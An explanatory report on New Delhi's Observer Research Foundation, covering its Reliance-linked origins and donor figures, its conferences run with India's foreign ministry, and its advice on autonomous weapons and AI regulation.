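# The Observer Research Foundation and its work on AI governance and geopolitics

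## The foundation and its funders since 1990

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) is a think tank in New Delhi. It advises officials, runs conferences, and publishes research on India's foreign policy, security, economy, energy and technology. It now regularly covers artificial intelligence. ORF has about 120 staff, other centres in Mumbai, Chennai and Kolkata, and affiliates in Washington and the Middle East.

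ORF's largest donor is Reliance Industries, a conglomerate that the Ambani family controls, with businesses ranging from petrochemicals to mobile phone networks. Much of what ORF writes about relates to those businesses, so judging how far to trust its advice starts with looking at its funding.

### Origins in a newspaper

Dhirubhai Ambani, the founder of Reliance, wanted a newspaper because press coverage had hurt him. *Readiness and Reliance* (2019), an investigation of ORF by the Indian magazine The Caravan, traces this to 1986, when the Indian Express ran articles alleging that Reliance had manipulated its share price, evaded duties and exceeded the limits of its licence to make polyester feedstock. Government scrutiny cost the company money. In late 1988 Ambani's son-in-law bought Commerce, a financially troubled Bombay weekly with a useful economic research bureau. Its new owners turned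 it into a daily, the Observer of Business and Politics.

The paper first appeared in December 1989, just as Rajiv Gandhi's government, which had become friendly to Reliance, lost power to a coalition under V.P. Singh that was not friendly to the company. The first editor left within months to become Singh's media adviser. Ambani replaced him with R.K. Mishra, who already edited another paper in which Ambani held a controlling stake.

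ORF began on 5 September 1990, less than a year after the first issue of the Observer, and took the newspaper's name. Baljit Kapoor, listed as a founder member on ORF's trustees' page, had left the Times of India in November 1989 to become senior vice-president of the Observer newspapers. In an interview recalled in The Caravan, Ambani called the Indian government his most important external environment and said, "Selling the idea is the most important thing." He said this some years before ORF existed, so it is evidence of how he thought about business in general and only indirect evidence of his motive for the think tank.

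The Observer Research Foundation's own account of its beginnings doesn't mention the newspaper. It describes a country that was entering the international economy and needed "an independent forum" to work out policy. ORF says it brought leading economists and policymakers together for the first time to present an agenda for economic reform. India's large reforms followed in 1991, when the government dismantled much of the licensing system and opened the economy to trade. The two accounts are broadly compatible. A company that had just been in trouble over the terms of an industrial licence had good reason to fund economists who wanted fewer licences, and those economists may still have been right.

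### Growth, affiliates and people

ORF moved from domestic reform into foreign policy. Sarkar's *Think tanks in India and the United States* reports that it once aspired to be the "Indian Brookings", after the Brookings Institution in Washington. ORF opened a base in Washington in 2019. The Caravan's *Parent Entity* (2020) reported that in September 2019 ORF hired Dhruva Jaishankar, formerly of Brookings India, to direct a new US initiative. His father, S. Jaishankar, had become India's external affairs minister four months earlier.

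Dhruva Jaishankar now heads ORF America. It works on technology policy as well as security, energy and economics, and ORF America's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* page carries its own tax returns and audited accounts for 2021 to 2024. It raises and reports its money separately, so none of the totals given below for New Delhi include it. Samir Saran, ORF's president, sits on the American board and is also president of ORF Middle East. An "Observer Research Foundation Africa" turns up in the records as well, as the payer of about 99 lakh rupees to New Delhi in 2019. (A lakh is one hundred thousand; a crore, the larger unit in Indian accounts, is ten million.)

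Several units of the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi work on technology. According to the foundation's June 2026 staff list, Sameer Patil directs the Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology, and Shruti Sharma is an associate director in the Digital Societies Initiative. A third unit, the Cyber Initiative, grew with American foundation funding in the second half of the 2010s.

The same staff list gives an idea of ORF's standing. Rudra Chaudhuri, who works on technology in diplomacy and statecraft, was director of Carnegie India, the Delhi centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, before he became a vice-president of ORF. C. Raja Mohan had gone the other way: he co-wrote a defence report for ORF in 2014 and became Carnegie India's founding director in 2016. S. Paul Kapur is on leave from ORF to serve as US assistant secretary of state for South and Central Asian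 affairs. (The State Department is an ORF donor too, and was one years before the 2026 list.)

The University of Pennsylvania's Global Go To Think Tank Index ranked ORF 20th in the world in its 2020 edition, up from 118th in the 2015 edition according to Global Government Forum's *The remarkable rise of India’s think tanks*. The index polled peers and experts, so it measured reputation more than the quality or effect of research. Khanna (2025), in *Funding think tanks is a strategic imperative*, counts more than 600 think tanks in India. Few of them place a staff member in a senior post in a foreign government.

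### Reliance's share of the money

Reliance supplied about 95% of the Observer Research Foundation's (ORF) budget until 2009 and about 65% by 2015, the Hindustan Times reported in August 2015. From 2016 onwards, readers can calculate the share from ORF's quarterly lists of gifts, which separate Indian and foreign donors. Added together by financial year (April to March in India), the lists give the following figures.

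| Financial year | Reliance (crore rupees) | All declared gifts (crore rupees) | Reliance's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 21.3 | 40.4 | 53% |
| 2020–21 | 10.3 | 27.2 | 38% |
| 2021–22 | 14.5 | 34.6 | 42% |
| 2022–23 | 17.0 | 57.6 | 30% |
| 2023–24 | 17.0 | 54.1 | 31% |
| 2024–25 | 22.5 | 55.4 | 41% |

(The figure for 2020–21 includes 1.25 crore from a sister company, Reliance Ventures. Gifts may not be ORF's whole income, so these percentages are not strictly comparable with the newspaper's.)

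Reliance gave ORF slightly more rupees in 2024–25 than it had eight years before, though inflation has reduced their value. The usual account that ORF has been reducing its dependence on Reliance is therefore wrong in rupee terms. Reliance's share of ORF's funding fell because other donors arrived, but it rose again by ten percentage points in the last year for which both lists exist.

That year, Indian donors gave 36.98 crore and foreign donors 18.46 crore, for a total of 55.44 crore. Reliance gave 22.5 crore, or 40.6% of the total. The next largest donor was the Indian arm of Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, with 8.5 crore. Together, the two oil companies supplied more than half of ORF's declared gifts. The Gates Foundation gave 4.2 crore and the US State Department 2.2 crore. Google, Microsoft and Facebook together gave 1.67 crore, about 3% of the total. They have given more at other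 times (Microsoft alone gave 1.66 crore in December 2023), but on these figures ORF does not depend on American technology companies to keep going.

Even 41% understates what Reliance means to ORF, because of the kind of money it gives. ORF marks each Indian gift either as project funding, for a stated piece of work, or as "Core Funding & General Grant", which it may spend as it chooses. In 2024–25 Reliance was the only Indian donor in the second group. Over the nine years from April 2016 the only others, apart from Reliance Ventures, were a housing finance company that gave 3 crore in 2016–17 and Coca-Cola, which gave 1.5 crore in late 2022. Reliance paid in 35 of the 36 quarters. (The foreign list does not state purposes, so some core money may be there too.)

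Project money pays for a study or a workshop and ends when ORF delivers it. Core money covers rent and the salaries of people who are between projects, and it lets ORF take up a subject before any sponsor asks for it. If Aramco stopped paying, ORF would lose Aramco's projects, but if Reliance stopped, ORF would have to decide which staff it could keep. It came close to that in the first year of the pandemic, when Reliance's gifts, including the sister company's contribution, fell by 40%, from 17.2 crore in 2019–20 to 10.3 crore. All the other donors on the Indian list gave a total of 1.9 crore that year, far less than the 6.9 crore drop.

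### Foreign money and the licence to receive it

Foreign gifts have since grown quickly, from 18.5 crore in 2024–25 to 29.5 crore in 2025–26. The increase came entirely from the Gates Foundation, whose gifts rose from 4.2 crore to 19.1 crore, including a single payment of 9 crore in February 2026. Gifts from all other foreign donors fell from 14.3 crore to 10.4 crore.

The Indian list ends at March 2025, so there is no matching figure for Reliance. If Indian donors had given the same amounts as the year before, Reliance's share would have fallen to about 34% and Gates's would have been about 29%. ORF would then have two dominant donors instead of one, which is healthier but still far from a broad donor base.

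Foreign money also carries a risk. Indian organisations need a government licence under the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act to take money from abroad, and the government can withdraw it. Tax authorities visited the Centre for Policy Research, another Delhi think tank, in September 2022. The government suspended the centre's licence in February 2023 and later cancelled it. The centre called the cancellation "incomprehensible and disproportionate", and said that officials had equated the policy reports on its website with current affairs programming. ORF also mostly produces policy reports that it publishes online. The more it replaces Reliance's money with foreign money, the more funding it could lose if its work offends a ministry.

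### Who has paid for the technology work

ORF does not list the subject of any gift, so readers cannot calculate from its lists how much it receives for work on AI. Some donors disclose more.

The Hewlett Foundation, a Californian philanthropy, gave ORF $103,000 for the Cyber Initiative in July 2016 (Hewlett Foundation, *Observer Research Foundation*, 2016) and another $130,000 in May 2017 (Hewlett Foundation, *Observer Research Foundation*, 2017). The grants were meant to build a community of experts in government, business and civil society who could discuss online security and civil liberties in the same terms, and to have ORF host regional talks on the rules of state behaviour in cyberspace. A $150,000 grant in August 2020 was for enlarging the team, commissioning outside research and holding workshops (Hewlett Foundation, *Observer Research Foundation*, 2020). ORF's list of foreign funding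 includes two further Hewlett payments, in October 2018 and October 2019, totalling 1.7 crore.

There are no Hewlett Foundation grants to ORF after September 2020. Hewlett has since closed its own Cyber Initiative. Its *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative* calls the programme "indispensable" to the field but admits that this is hard to prove. ORF's influence on Indian policy is also hard to prove.

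The clearest case of funding for ORF's AI work is a small grant from the MacArthur Foundation, based in Chicago. In 2026 it gave $50,000 over six months for a policy brief on AI for inclusion, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Observer Research Foundation*. A payment of 45 lakh rupees from MacArthur in February 2026, about the same sum at the exchange rate of the time, is probably this grant. MacArthur's four earlier grants to ORF, of $500,000 each in 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2024, all went to climate finance and total forty times the AI grant.

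Chinese money caused ORF more embarrassment than any of this. China's consulate in Kolkata made three payments in 2016 and one in December 2017, for a total of 1.76 crore. Singh (2020) wrote about them in *ORF too got China fund*, published in the Delhi newspaper The Pioneer in June 2020, while Indian and Chinese troops faced each other in Ladakh and Indian politicians were attacking one another over old Chinese donations. Singh took the figures from ORF's own website. The largest payment, 1.07 crore on the last day of 2016, was substantial for a consulate, but all Chinese gifts that financial year made up about 3% of ORF's declared total, compared with 53% from Reliance. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, gave 10 lakh through its Indian company in late 2016. ORF's lists show no payment from the consulate after 2017.

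### The board and the claim of independence

Two of ORF's eight trustees hold senior posts with Reliance. Jagannatha Kumar, the honorary treasurer, is chief executive of the Reliance Foundation, the group's charitable arm. B. Srinivasan is a group president at Reliance Industries, chief of staff in its chairman's office and head of its corporate communications. Saran, also a trustee, once worked in corporate communications at Reliance, and Kapoor came to ORF from the Ambani newspapers.

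The chairman, Sunjoy Joshi, spent more than 25 years in the civil service, where he handled oil and gas exploration at the petroleum ministry and represented the government on the boards of state oil companies. The others are a former member of parliament, Annu Tandon, and two industrialists, Bharat Goenka of the software company Tally and Rajesh Shah of the steelmaker Mukand. Serving Reliance executives therefore cannot outvote the rest, but one of them looks after the accounts, and ORF depends on Reliance more than on any other donor.

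The Caravan concluded that ORF "remains deeply tied to Reliance both financially and operationally", and that it had spent nearly three decades influencing government policy behind the scenes. ORF said then, and has maintained since, that it works independently, and its mandate promises "non-partisan, independent, well-researched analyses". The donor lists and the board support the magazine's claim about ties to Reliance, but they don't show whether Reliance's money alters what ORF's researchers write, which has to be judged from the writing itself.

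In July 2014, for example, two months after Narendra Modi took office, *Rebalance and Reform*, a report by Saran, Raja Mohan and two other ORF authors, asked the new government to bring private companies into defence research and manufacturing on a large scale and to raise the defence budget. Counterview (2014), an Indian news site, attributed the request to "Reliance Industries Ltd's New Delhi-based think-tank".

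The advice suited Reliance, since a large private conglomerate is exactly the kind of company such a policy would attract. But this is weak evidence of influence, because the advice also suited the government of the day and many strategists with no tie to Reliance. The government had just raised the limit on foreign ownership in defence to 49%, a sign that opinion in Delhi was already moving towards private capital. The American arms maker Lockheed Martin, another regular ORF donor in later years, had its own reasons to like a bigger Indian defence budget.

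Telecoms and data would be a harder test of ORF's independence, because its donors want different things there. Reliance owns Jio, a very large telecoms and data business. A data localisation law, which requires companies to store Indians' data in India, would tend to bring work to Indian owners of data centres and raise costs for American platforms. ORF has taken money from both sides, and the sides themselves can shift. In 2020 Facebook bought a stake in Jio for about $6 billion, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Facebook had given ORF at least 3.3 crore in the financial year that ended that March, and it gave another 2.5 crore the next year. An ORF paper that argued for rules Jio opposed, on data storage or on who may build AI data centres, would be better evidence of independence than any statement in ORF's mandate.

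## Technology conferences and the tie to India's foreign ministry

ORF tries to reach officials through conferences as much as through papers. Its first big technology conference, CyFy, focused on cybersecurity. It runs its largest event, the Raisina Dialogue, with India's foreign ministry, the Ministry of External Affairs (MEA), which pays part of the cost and sends its minister. ORF therefore has reason to please the ministry as well as its other patron, Reliance.

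### CyFy

The first CyFy conference took place at the Oberoi Hotel in New Delhi on 14 and 15 October 2013, according to the Centre for Internet & Society (2013), an Indian research group whose director spoke there. ORF organised it with the Federation of Indian Chambers of Commerce and Industry. Index on Censorship, a British free-speech organisation, reported that the secretariat of India's National Security Council supported the event. Raytheon, an American arms manufacturer, and the Bombay Stock Exchange sponsored it.

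The Observer Research Foundation's agenda, *The India Conference on Cyber Security & Cyber Governance*, reflects Edward Snowden's exposure of American mass surveillance four months earlier. One session covered how Indian law could fit with international norms, and another covered whether treating the internet as a security matter endangers free expression. The last panel took its title from PRISM, one of the programmes Snowden revealed. AI was not on the agenda. The speakers included the national security adviser, the communications minister and a senior Reliance executive.

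CyFy soon brought ORF closer to government. In its programme for the second edition, the Observer Research Foundation (2014) wrote that the government had invited it to join a working group on internet governance for three years, and called this official recognition of the conference's success. Officials may have had other reasons for the invitation, but it gave ORF a place in a group that advised the communications ministry a few months after its first cyber conference. ORF's access did not depend on one party. The Congress-led government lost power in May 2014, and the new communications minister, from Modi's party, was on that year's list of CyFy speakers.

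The 2014 CyFy conference drew about 350 people, up from 250 on the busier day of the first, and had over 55 speakers from 12 countries, according to Digital Watch's *Cyfy 2015* (2015). Its sessions covered terrorism online, preparation for cyber conflict, and ICANN, the California-based organisation that manages the internet's domain names. The third conference, in October 2015, opened with a panel on cyber arms control. The CyFy agenda lists a US intelligence official as chair and a Russian academic among the panellists.

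By its fifth edition, in October 2017, CyFy was a conference on "technology, security and society". Its opening panel, with speakers from ORF, Twitter and an international commission on cyberspace, discussed how India could regulate social media without damaging free expression. The Internet Governance Project, an academic group in the United States, thought the choice of speakers showed that India was "more willing to hear from the western world than to promote its own agenda". Twitter was also a donor to ORF, which declared 6.5 lakh rupees from the company for July to September 2017, along with 3 lakh from Microsoft and 1.68 crore from Facebook. The declaration doesn't link these gifts to CyFy, though they came in the three months before the conference.

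AI came into CyFy as a cybersecurity problem. An employee of the American security company Palo Alto Networks attended the sixth edition in October 2018 and wrote in *CyFy* (2018) that a main theme was how AI and internet-connected devices affect people's ability to manage cyber risk. Over five years, the programme's focus had moved from who should govern the internet to how new technologies might affect the people and systems on it.

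CyFy also had a companion journal, Digital Debates, and an African offshoot, CyFy Africa. The last edition with a clear public record was in 2021, when the information minister, Anurag Thakur, spoke (Observer Research Foundation, *ORF CyFy 2021*, 2021). It is uncertain whether ORF still holds the conference. ORF's page on its trustees calls CyFy an annual conference, but parts of that page are long out of date. For example, it lists Annu Tandon as a member of a parliament that ended in 2014.

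### How the Raisina Dialogue works

The Dialogue first met in March 2016 and is named after Raisina Hill, where India's central government has its main offices. In 2015, the MEA had assigned its policy planning division, which deals with think tanks, to create Indian conferences that foreign leaders would want to attend. S. Jaishankar was then foreign secretary, the ministry's top civil servant, and The Caravan dates a large expansion of the ministry's partnerships with private think tanks to his tenure.

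ORF bears much of the cost and does much of the organising, according to the magazine, while the ministry contributes official standing and some money. Samir Saran, ORF's president, curates the event. The ministry also supplies its minister's time. Vinay Kwatra, a later foreign secretary, told Parliament's Committee on External Affairs that when a foreign minister comes to Delhi for the Dialogue, India's own minister will usually have to meet the visitor, so the ministry checks who is free before it commits itself (*India's Policy Planning and Role of Think Tanks*, 2023). A foreign minister who attends can thus expect some diplomacy as well as a panel discussion, which a private think tank could not offer alone.

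Kwatra recalled that the Raisina Dialogue began with about 100 people in the room. He said companies once had to be persuaded to pay for it, but now "sponsors fight with each other to come to Raisina Dialogue". In March 2023 it drew Italy's prime minister, at least thirty foreign ministers and delegations from more than 100 countries. Modi opened the 2024 edition and the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, gave the keynote, according to the High Commission of India, Canberra's *Raisina Dialogue 2024* (2024). Business leaders, journalists and academics also attend. ORF publishes a journal for the event, the Raisina Files, which the Wikipedia article *Raisina Dialogue* describes as commentaries by prominent speakers and delegates.

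Committee members asked Kwatra how an independent think tank's conference relates to the government. He answered that ORF was independent and that the ministry worked with it because it invited political leaders to its conferences. This explains little, since other Delhi think tanks invite political leaders too. Kwatra had been franker about the ministry's aims earlier in the hearing, when he said it was a conscious decision that "the Raisina Dialogue will become the global benchmark to reflect Indian ...". The ministry lists its flagship conferences under "narrative building", one of the three tasks of its policy planning division.

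Kwatra also said that speakers at the Dialogue criticise Indian foreign policy to some degree, and that his planners learn from the outsiders they hear. A conference that presented only the government's position would not attract thirty foreign ministers. But ORF needs the ministry's help every year, so it has good reason to keep the criticism polite, and the Dialogue is likely to include less of it than a paper ORF publishes alone.

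### A second foundation

ORF no longer describes itself as the only body behind the Dialogue. According to its trustees page, Saran also founded and heads a separate body, RPIF, which runs the Dialogue and related events. The World Economic Forum's profile *Samir Saran* gives the body's full name, Raisina Policy Institute Foundation, and credits it with organising the event. Neither page gives RPIF's legal form or any accounts. Observer Research Foundation's *Raisina Dialogue* (2025) still named ORF as the host, in partnership with the ministry, and in December 2025 Asia Media Centre's *Dr Samir Saran* (2025) introduced ORF as the organisation that "puts together" the Dialogue.

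ORF's lists of Indian donors from April 2016 to March 2025 do not include RPIF. If a sponsor pays RPIF directly, the gift will not appear in ORF's declarations, and ORF's published total will understate the funding for its best-known event. Kwatra told MPs that the Dialogue publishes a list of its sponsors, but names without amounts would not show whether one company dominates, as Reliance does at ORF.

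### What the ministry pays

The ministry's own payments can be checked from both ends. Ministry of External Affairs' *Financial Assistance to the Universities/Institutions* lists grants by event from April 2016 to March 2021, and ORF's declarations show what it received up to March 2025. (The BRICS column covers research and a conference on the group that Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa formed.)

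| Financial year | Ministry's list: Raisina Dialogue (crore rupees) | Ministry's list: BRICS work (crore rupees) | ORF's declared receipts from the ministry (crore rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 1.44 |
| 2017–18 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.99 |
| 2018–19 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.03 |
| 2019–20 | 1.00 | none | none |
| 2020–21 | none | none | 1.04 |
| 2021–22 | – | – | none |
| 2022–23 | – | – | 1.70 |
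| 2023–24 | – | – | 5.20 |
| 2024–25 | – | – | 1.55 |

Tax and late payment explain some of the differences between the two lists. The ministry's grant for the Dialogue in 2018–19 was 99,18,114 rupees. Without goods and services tax at 18%, that comes to 84,05,181 rupees, within a rupee of what ORF declared for January to March 2019. The ministry's 1 crore for 2019–20 likewise comes to the 84.7 lakh that ORF declared at the end of 2020, most of a year after the Dialogue was held.

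ORF labels every ministry payment "Project Funding", but some can be matched to the Dialogue. The ministry paid about 1 crore a year for the Dialogue, before tax. Two payments in 2022–23, of 84 lakh and 86 lakh, are close to that sum after tax. According to the ministry's records, two Dialogues fell in that financial year, so the payments were probably for them.

gfiles, an Indian magazine about government, quotes a higher total from a parliamentary answer: 4.46 crore for the Dialogue between 2014 and 2020, compared with 3.79 crore in the ministry's list. The list begins a month after the first Dialogue, which probably explains the difference. ORF received 66 lakh from the ministry in the following quarter, roughly the missing amount.

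The ministry gave an unusually large 5.20 crore in 2023–24, in four payments of between 15 lakh and 2.08 crore, none of them near the usual figure. Part of the increase may be due to ORF's work that year for Think20, the think-tank forum of the G20 group of large economies, which India chaired until the end of November 2023. The payments made up almost a tenth of ORF's declared gifts and made the ministry its second-largest Indian donor, after Reliance. A year later the ministry's contribution was back to 1.55 crore, under 3% of declared gifts. The ministry may have spent less, or some of its money may now go to RPIF.

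ORF could survive without the ministry's money. Over nine years the ministry gave it about ₹14 crore, less than Reliance gave in 2024–25 alone. The ministry gets good value for its money. In 2019–20 it gave ₹27 crore to its own two research bodies, the Indian Council of World Affairs and the Research and Information System for Developing Countries (RIS). RIS has had no more than eight permanent scholars at any time since 2006, because the government restricts new posts, and it often has to look for outside venues for its conferences. For an extra ₹1 crore, the ministry got an event that neither body could easily have staged.

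### The Jaishankars

The Caravan made its conflict-of-interest charge in December 2020. In 2017, when S. Jaishankar was foreign secretary and his son Dhruva worked at Brookings India, Dhruva told the magazine's reporter that he kept a "firewall" between his professional and personal lives. He gave the example that Brookings was the only major Indian foreign policy think tank where his father had not spoken. By the end of 2019, Jaishankar was foreign minister and Dhruva worked for ORF. In January 2020, Jaishankar launched a book co-written by Saran at an ORF event, and he and Dhruva both spoke at the Dialogue. That September, Saran interviewed Jaishankar about the minister's own book in an online discussion hosted by ORF. The magazine concluded that the firewall was "crumbling, if not entirely gone".

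There is no sign in the ministry's accounts that the appointment brought ORF more money. The ministry was already co-hosting the Dialogue three years before Dhruva Jaishankar arrived, and its grant was 99 lakh in the year before he joined and 1 crore in the year he did. It gave another think tank, the India Foundation, almost the same for its Indian Ocean Conference, 96 lakh and then 99.9 lakh. The jump in 2023–24 came four years after the appointment and didn't last. ORF America, which Dhruva Jaishankar now heads, also keeps its own accounts.

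The charge is stronger where it concerns the minister's time, which donor lists don't record. A minister who appears at a think tank's events makes it more attractive to sponsors and foreign guests, which helps everyone who works there, including a relative. The ties also go well beyond family. In February 2024, while the ministry was paying ORF, the think tank published *Raisina Chronicles* (Jaishankar and Saran, 2024), a book about the Dialogue under the names of the serving minister and ORF's president. This would raise a question about ORF's independence even if the minister's son didn't work there.

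Kwatra gave evidence to Parliament two years after the article, but the committee asked about ORF's status and not the family, so his evidence does not address the charge. Other critics have asked why the ministry chose ORF at all. M.K. Bhadrakumar, a retired Indian diplomat, called the 2025 Dialogue "a wasteful extravaganza" in Rediff's *India's public diplomacy falls flat* (2025). He wanted an audit, and wrote that the MEA might be favouring an outside agency "for reasons best known to its decision makers". He also objected on policy grounds, because he thought the event needlessly provoked Russia. The ministry could answer his other complaints by publishing how it picks its partners and who approves the payments.

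### The ministry's other technology partners

ORF is one of several think tanks with this kind of arrangement. The MEA counts four flagship conferences, and the one on technology is Carnegie India's Global Technology Summit. The ministry gave Carnegie India 60 lakh for the summit in 2018–19, the same amount the next year, and 35 lakh in 2020–21. Carnegie India's *2026 Global Technology Summit* (2026) announced that the tenth edition would take place in New Delhi from 2 to 4 December 2026, with the ministry as co-host and international technology partnerships as the theme. S. Jaishankar also spoke at the summit, where he argued that AI would reshape the global order and that India would need its own capabilities and trusted partners, according to Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026).

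The foreign ministry therefore normally gives a flagship partner a grant, co-hosts its conference and sends the minister to speak. ORF gets more money than Carnegie India and has a larger event. But Carnegie India is better placed on AI because it has the ministry's main technology conference, while ORF has a general one that also covers wars and trade, which leaves less time for AI.

ORF did collaborate on a newer government event, the third Technology Dialogue. The three-day meeting in Bengaluru closed in the same week as Carnegie India's summit. IANS's *India advances global tech diplomacy, cooperation through Technology Dialogue 2026* (2026) names the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, the government's chief scientist, as convener. The other collaborators were the MEA, the Indian Institute of Science and an organisation called Global Innovation Square.

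The programme was closer to current AI policy than anything in CyFy's early agendas. One session covered safeguards on AI models and oversight of DNA synthesis, laboratory automation and autonomous systems. A roundtable with Switzerland, which will host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027, discussed how the two countries could widen access to AI infrastructure and build safeguards into it. Diplomats and policy specialists from France, Denmark, Britain and Malaysia joined a session on developing technology jointly with India. IANS relied on an official statement that does not separate ORF's contribution from its partners', so it is unclear whether ORF shaped these sessions or did little more than invite people to them.

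## Advice to India on autonomous weapons, AI regulation and AI capacity, 2018 to 2026

ORF advised India on autonomous weapons before it made many proposals for regulating AI. Since then its researchers have written about deepfakes, chips, skills and licences for AI companies. Much of this advice matches what the government was already doing or planning, so it is hard to tell whether ORF influenced the government.

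### Autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons can detect, select and attack targets without human intervention. In *Beyond the 'Lethal' in Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Trisha Ray, then a junior fellow in ORF's Cyber Initiative, asked what these weapons could do for "middle powers" such as India, South Korea, Indonesia and the Philippines. She thought the debate focused too much on the United States and China.

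She saw the easiest gains in border surveillance. India's Border Security Force has more than 250,000 personnel, who often work in harsh conditions. Between 2012 and 2018, 529 died by suicide and 491 died in action. Machines could patrol difficult ground and report anything unusual. South Korea, whose population is shrinking, had gone further and placed a sentry gun on its northern border that lets one operator control several weapons. After critics objected to the gun's fully autonomous mode, South Korea required a human to decide whether to fire.

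India had a surveillance system in the harbours of Mumbai and Visakhapatnam that could track intruders but not act against them. Ray proposed a version that could send out armed drones, issue warnings and fire warning shots, with a person deciding on any lethal attack. For cities, she imagined a swarm of drones that would map the area, mark hospitals and schools for protection, and shield troops from enemy drones. She considered full autonomy in a city unrealistic with the machine learning of 2018. But because an operator in a crowded battle might have too many decisions to approve one by one, she suggested that skilled operators supervise the system instead. This suggestion is weak because operators who can't keep up with the decisions can't supervise them properly.

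Ray's riskiest idea was that armed autonomous units, guided by a surveillance network, could destroy Pakistan's tactical nuclear weapons before Pakistan used them. She thought autonomous systems on the border could help prevent or calm conflicts, but using them this way could easily do the opposite, because a country that expects to lose its nuclear weapons early in a crisis has a reason to fire them sooner.

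Ray made three recommendations to India:

- train AI specialists who also understand military operations;
- create a "Futures Command" in each of the three services, to plan long-term purchases and work with private manufacturers;
- set up committees on human accountability inside these commands, to write rules on lethal force and make sure that engineers study how each system might fail.

The committees would matter because India has not signed the additional protocols to the Geneva Conventions, which include a duty to review new weapons.

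In an earlier brief for the Observer Research Foundation (2016), Bedavyasa Mohanty argued that governments could regulate how armies use autonomous weapons but could not stop their development, so India should build them, import the technology and help write the rules. He worried that Pakistan would get such weapons from China and reduce India's advantage in conventional forces. He also wanted an agreed definition of meaningful human control. Ray was more specific about the point at which a human should be involved in each use.

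Amoha Basrur returned to the subject in *India's AI Imperative* (2025), edited by Nandi, Chandola and Sarma. By then the defence ministry had set up a Defence AI Council and unveiled 75 AI products, in categories that included lethal autonomous weapons. Basrur mainly complained that no central body made decisions, so departments kept their data separate and risked duplicating work. She wanted one military AI strategy, directed by the Chief of Defence Staff. Ray's three separate commands might have made this problem worse.

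Basrur also called the funding inadequate, but her figures are inconsistent. She reports 100 crore rupees a year for military AI projects and an AI budget below 0.002% of defence spending. Together, these figures imply a defence budget of more than 50 lakh crore rupees, which is closer to the central government's entire annual budget.

She noted that India had not signed the international statements on responsible military AI from conferences in the Netherlands in 2023 and South Korea in 2024. She wrote that India would have to take a position on whether AI may make life-or-death decisions, but did not propose one. Her chapter is more useful than Ray's on how to organise military AI, but much vaguer on when a machine may kill.

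The government created the Defence AI Council in 2019, soon after Ray's paper, but there is little reason to credit ORF with it. An official task force on military AI had submitted its report in June 2018, six months before she published.

### The Tech Huddle of November 2023

ORF turned to civilian regulation on 23 November 2023, when it brought 25 people together in New Delhi for its first "Tech Huddle". Sharma, Sarma and colleagues, in *AI Governance in India*, wrote up the discussion. The participants came from companies, think tanks, law firms and universities, and a Microsoft representative was one of the lead speakers. The list of attendees includes no serving Indian official. (Microsoft has funded ORF, as has Coca-Cola, which also sent someone.)

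Participants discussed risks at three levels. Hardware can have physical vulnerabilities. The large models that other products depend on may be trained on unsuitable or deliberately corrupted data, or on data that people never agreed to share. Applications can leak confidential information or give malicious users new abilities. The group also worried about bias, intellectual property and who would be responsible when a system caused harm.

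The speakers were less united on what to do. Some wanted rules for each sector, while others preferred rules based on the level of risk. One view was that existing laws on data protection, information technology and criminal procedure would be enough if the government closed the gaps. Another proposal was something like a licence, similar to the process the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) uses to approve cloud providers. They also disagreed about timing, because hard rules might hold back a young industry and would soon need changing. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute these views to individual speakers, so it is unclear how many people held each one.

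Some of their recommendations conflict. They wanted an agency to license providers of AI technology and services, and all developers to use licensed providers. But they also thought new laws might be unnecessary, and did not want regulation to hurt developers with little money. A compulsory licence usually needs a law, and large companies can afford compliance more easily than startups can. The advice on health was more practical. It said safeguards should be cheap enough for underfunded health centres to follow, because otherwise those centres would stop contributing data.

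### "Moving Horizons"

In *‘Moving Horizons’*, Saran, Nandi and Patil (2024) made ORF's most ambitious proposal on AI regulation. The report grew out of a speech Samir Saran gave at Stanford University in April 2024. The three argue that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules, and that ethical principles without legal force achieve little.

They combine two approaches. In responsive regulation, the authorities support companies that cooperate and increase the pressure on those that don't. In risk-based regulation, they assess how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The combined framework has four parts:

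1. Officials define the problem, work out whom it will affect and how far the rules should reach, and bring in the right government department and outside groups.
2. They map and classify the risks by severity, cause and effect, then assign responsibility and liability to the companies and people involved.
3. Governments, businesses, users and academics agree on standards and compliance procedures, and revise them as the technology changes.
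4. If these fail, enforcement escalates. Companies regulate themselves first, then industry or professional bodies step in, then government regulators, and finally the authorities shut the system down.

Saran and colleagues call the fourth part "networked escalation", and expect companies to cooperate if they know the government can escalate. An Indian startup would probably take the threat seriously, but a large American company that runs its model abroad has less to fear unless India is prepared to block the service.

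The report also recommends regular audits, like those of company accounts, and a testing process based on the one for COVID-19 vaccines. Developers would test a product in a controlled setting, then on a large population, before selling it. The vaccine comparison is limited because people in a trial agree to take part and doctors follow their health, while people affected by an AI system may not know it exists.

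Some of the supporting evidence is careless. In a case study of sex robots, the authors value the industry at $200 million in 2022 but also report annual sales of 56,000 robots at $5,000 or more each, which would total at least $280 million.

The EU AI Act puts more weight on categories fixed in advance. Nandi and Yadav (2024), in *Digital Dreams, Real Challenges*, summarise its four tiers:

| Tier in the EU AI Act | Consequence |
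|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Prohibition |
| High risk | Strict obligations |
| Limited risk | Duties of transparency |
| Minimal risk | Encouragement to adopt voluntary codes |

The tier depends largely on what a system is for, so a company can often work out its duties before it sells anything. Under "Moving Horizons", a company's treatment would also depend on how well it had controlled the risk so far. Regulators could respond to a new danger without waiting for legislators to amend a list, and a careful small company might face less paperwork. But companies would find it harder to predict what the government would require.

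Saran and colleagues object to the EU's approach on the grounds that countries tolerate different levels of risk and interpret the same principles differently, and that some risk remains even after strict controls. These criticisms are fair, but they apply to ORF's framework too, since it also asks officials to classify risks by severity and provides no scale for doing so.

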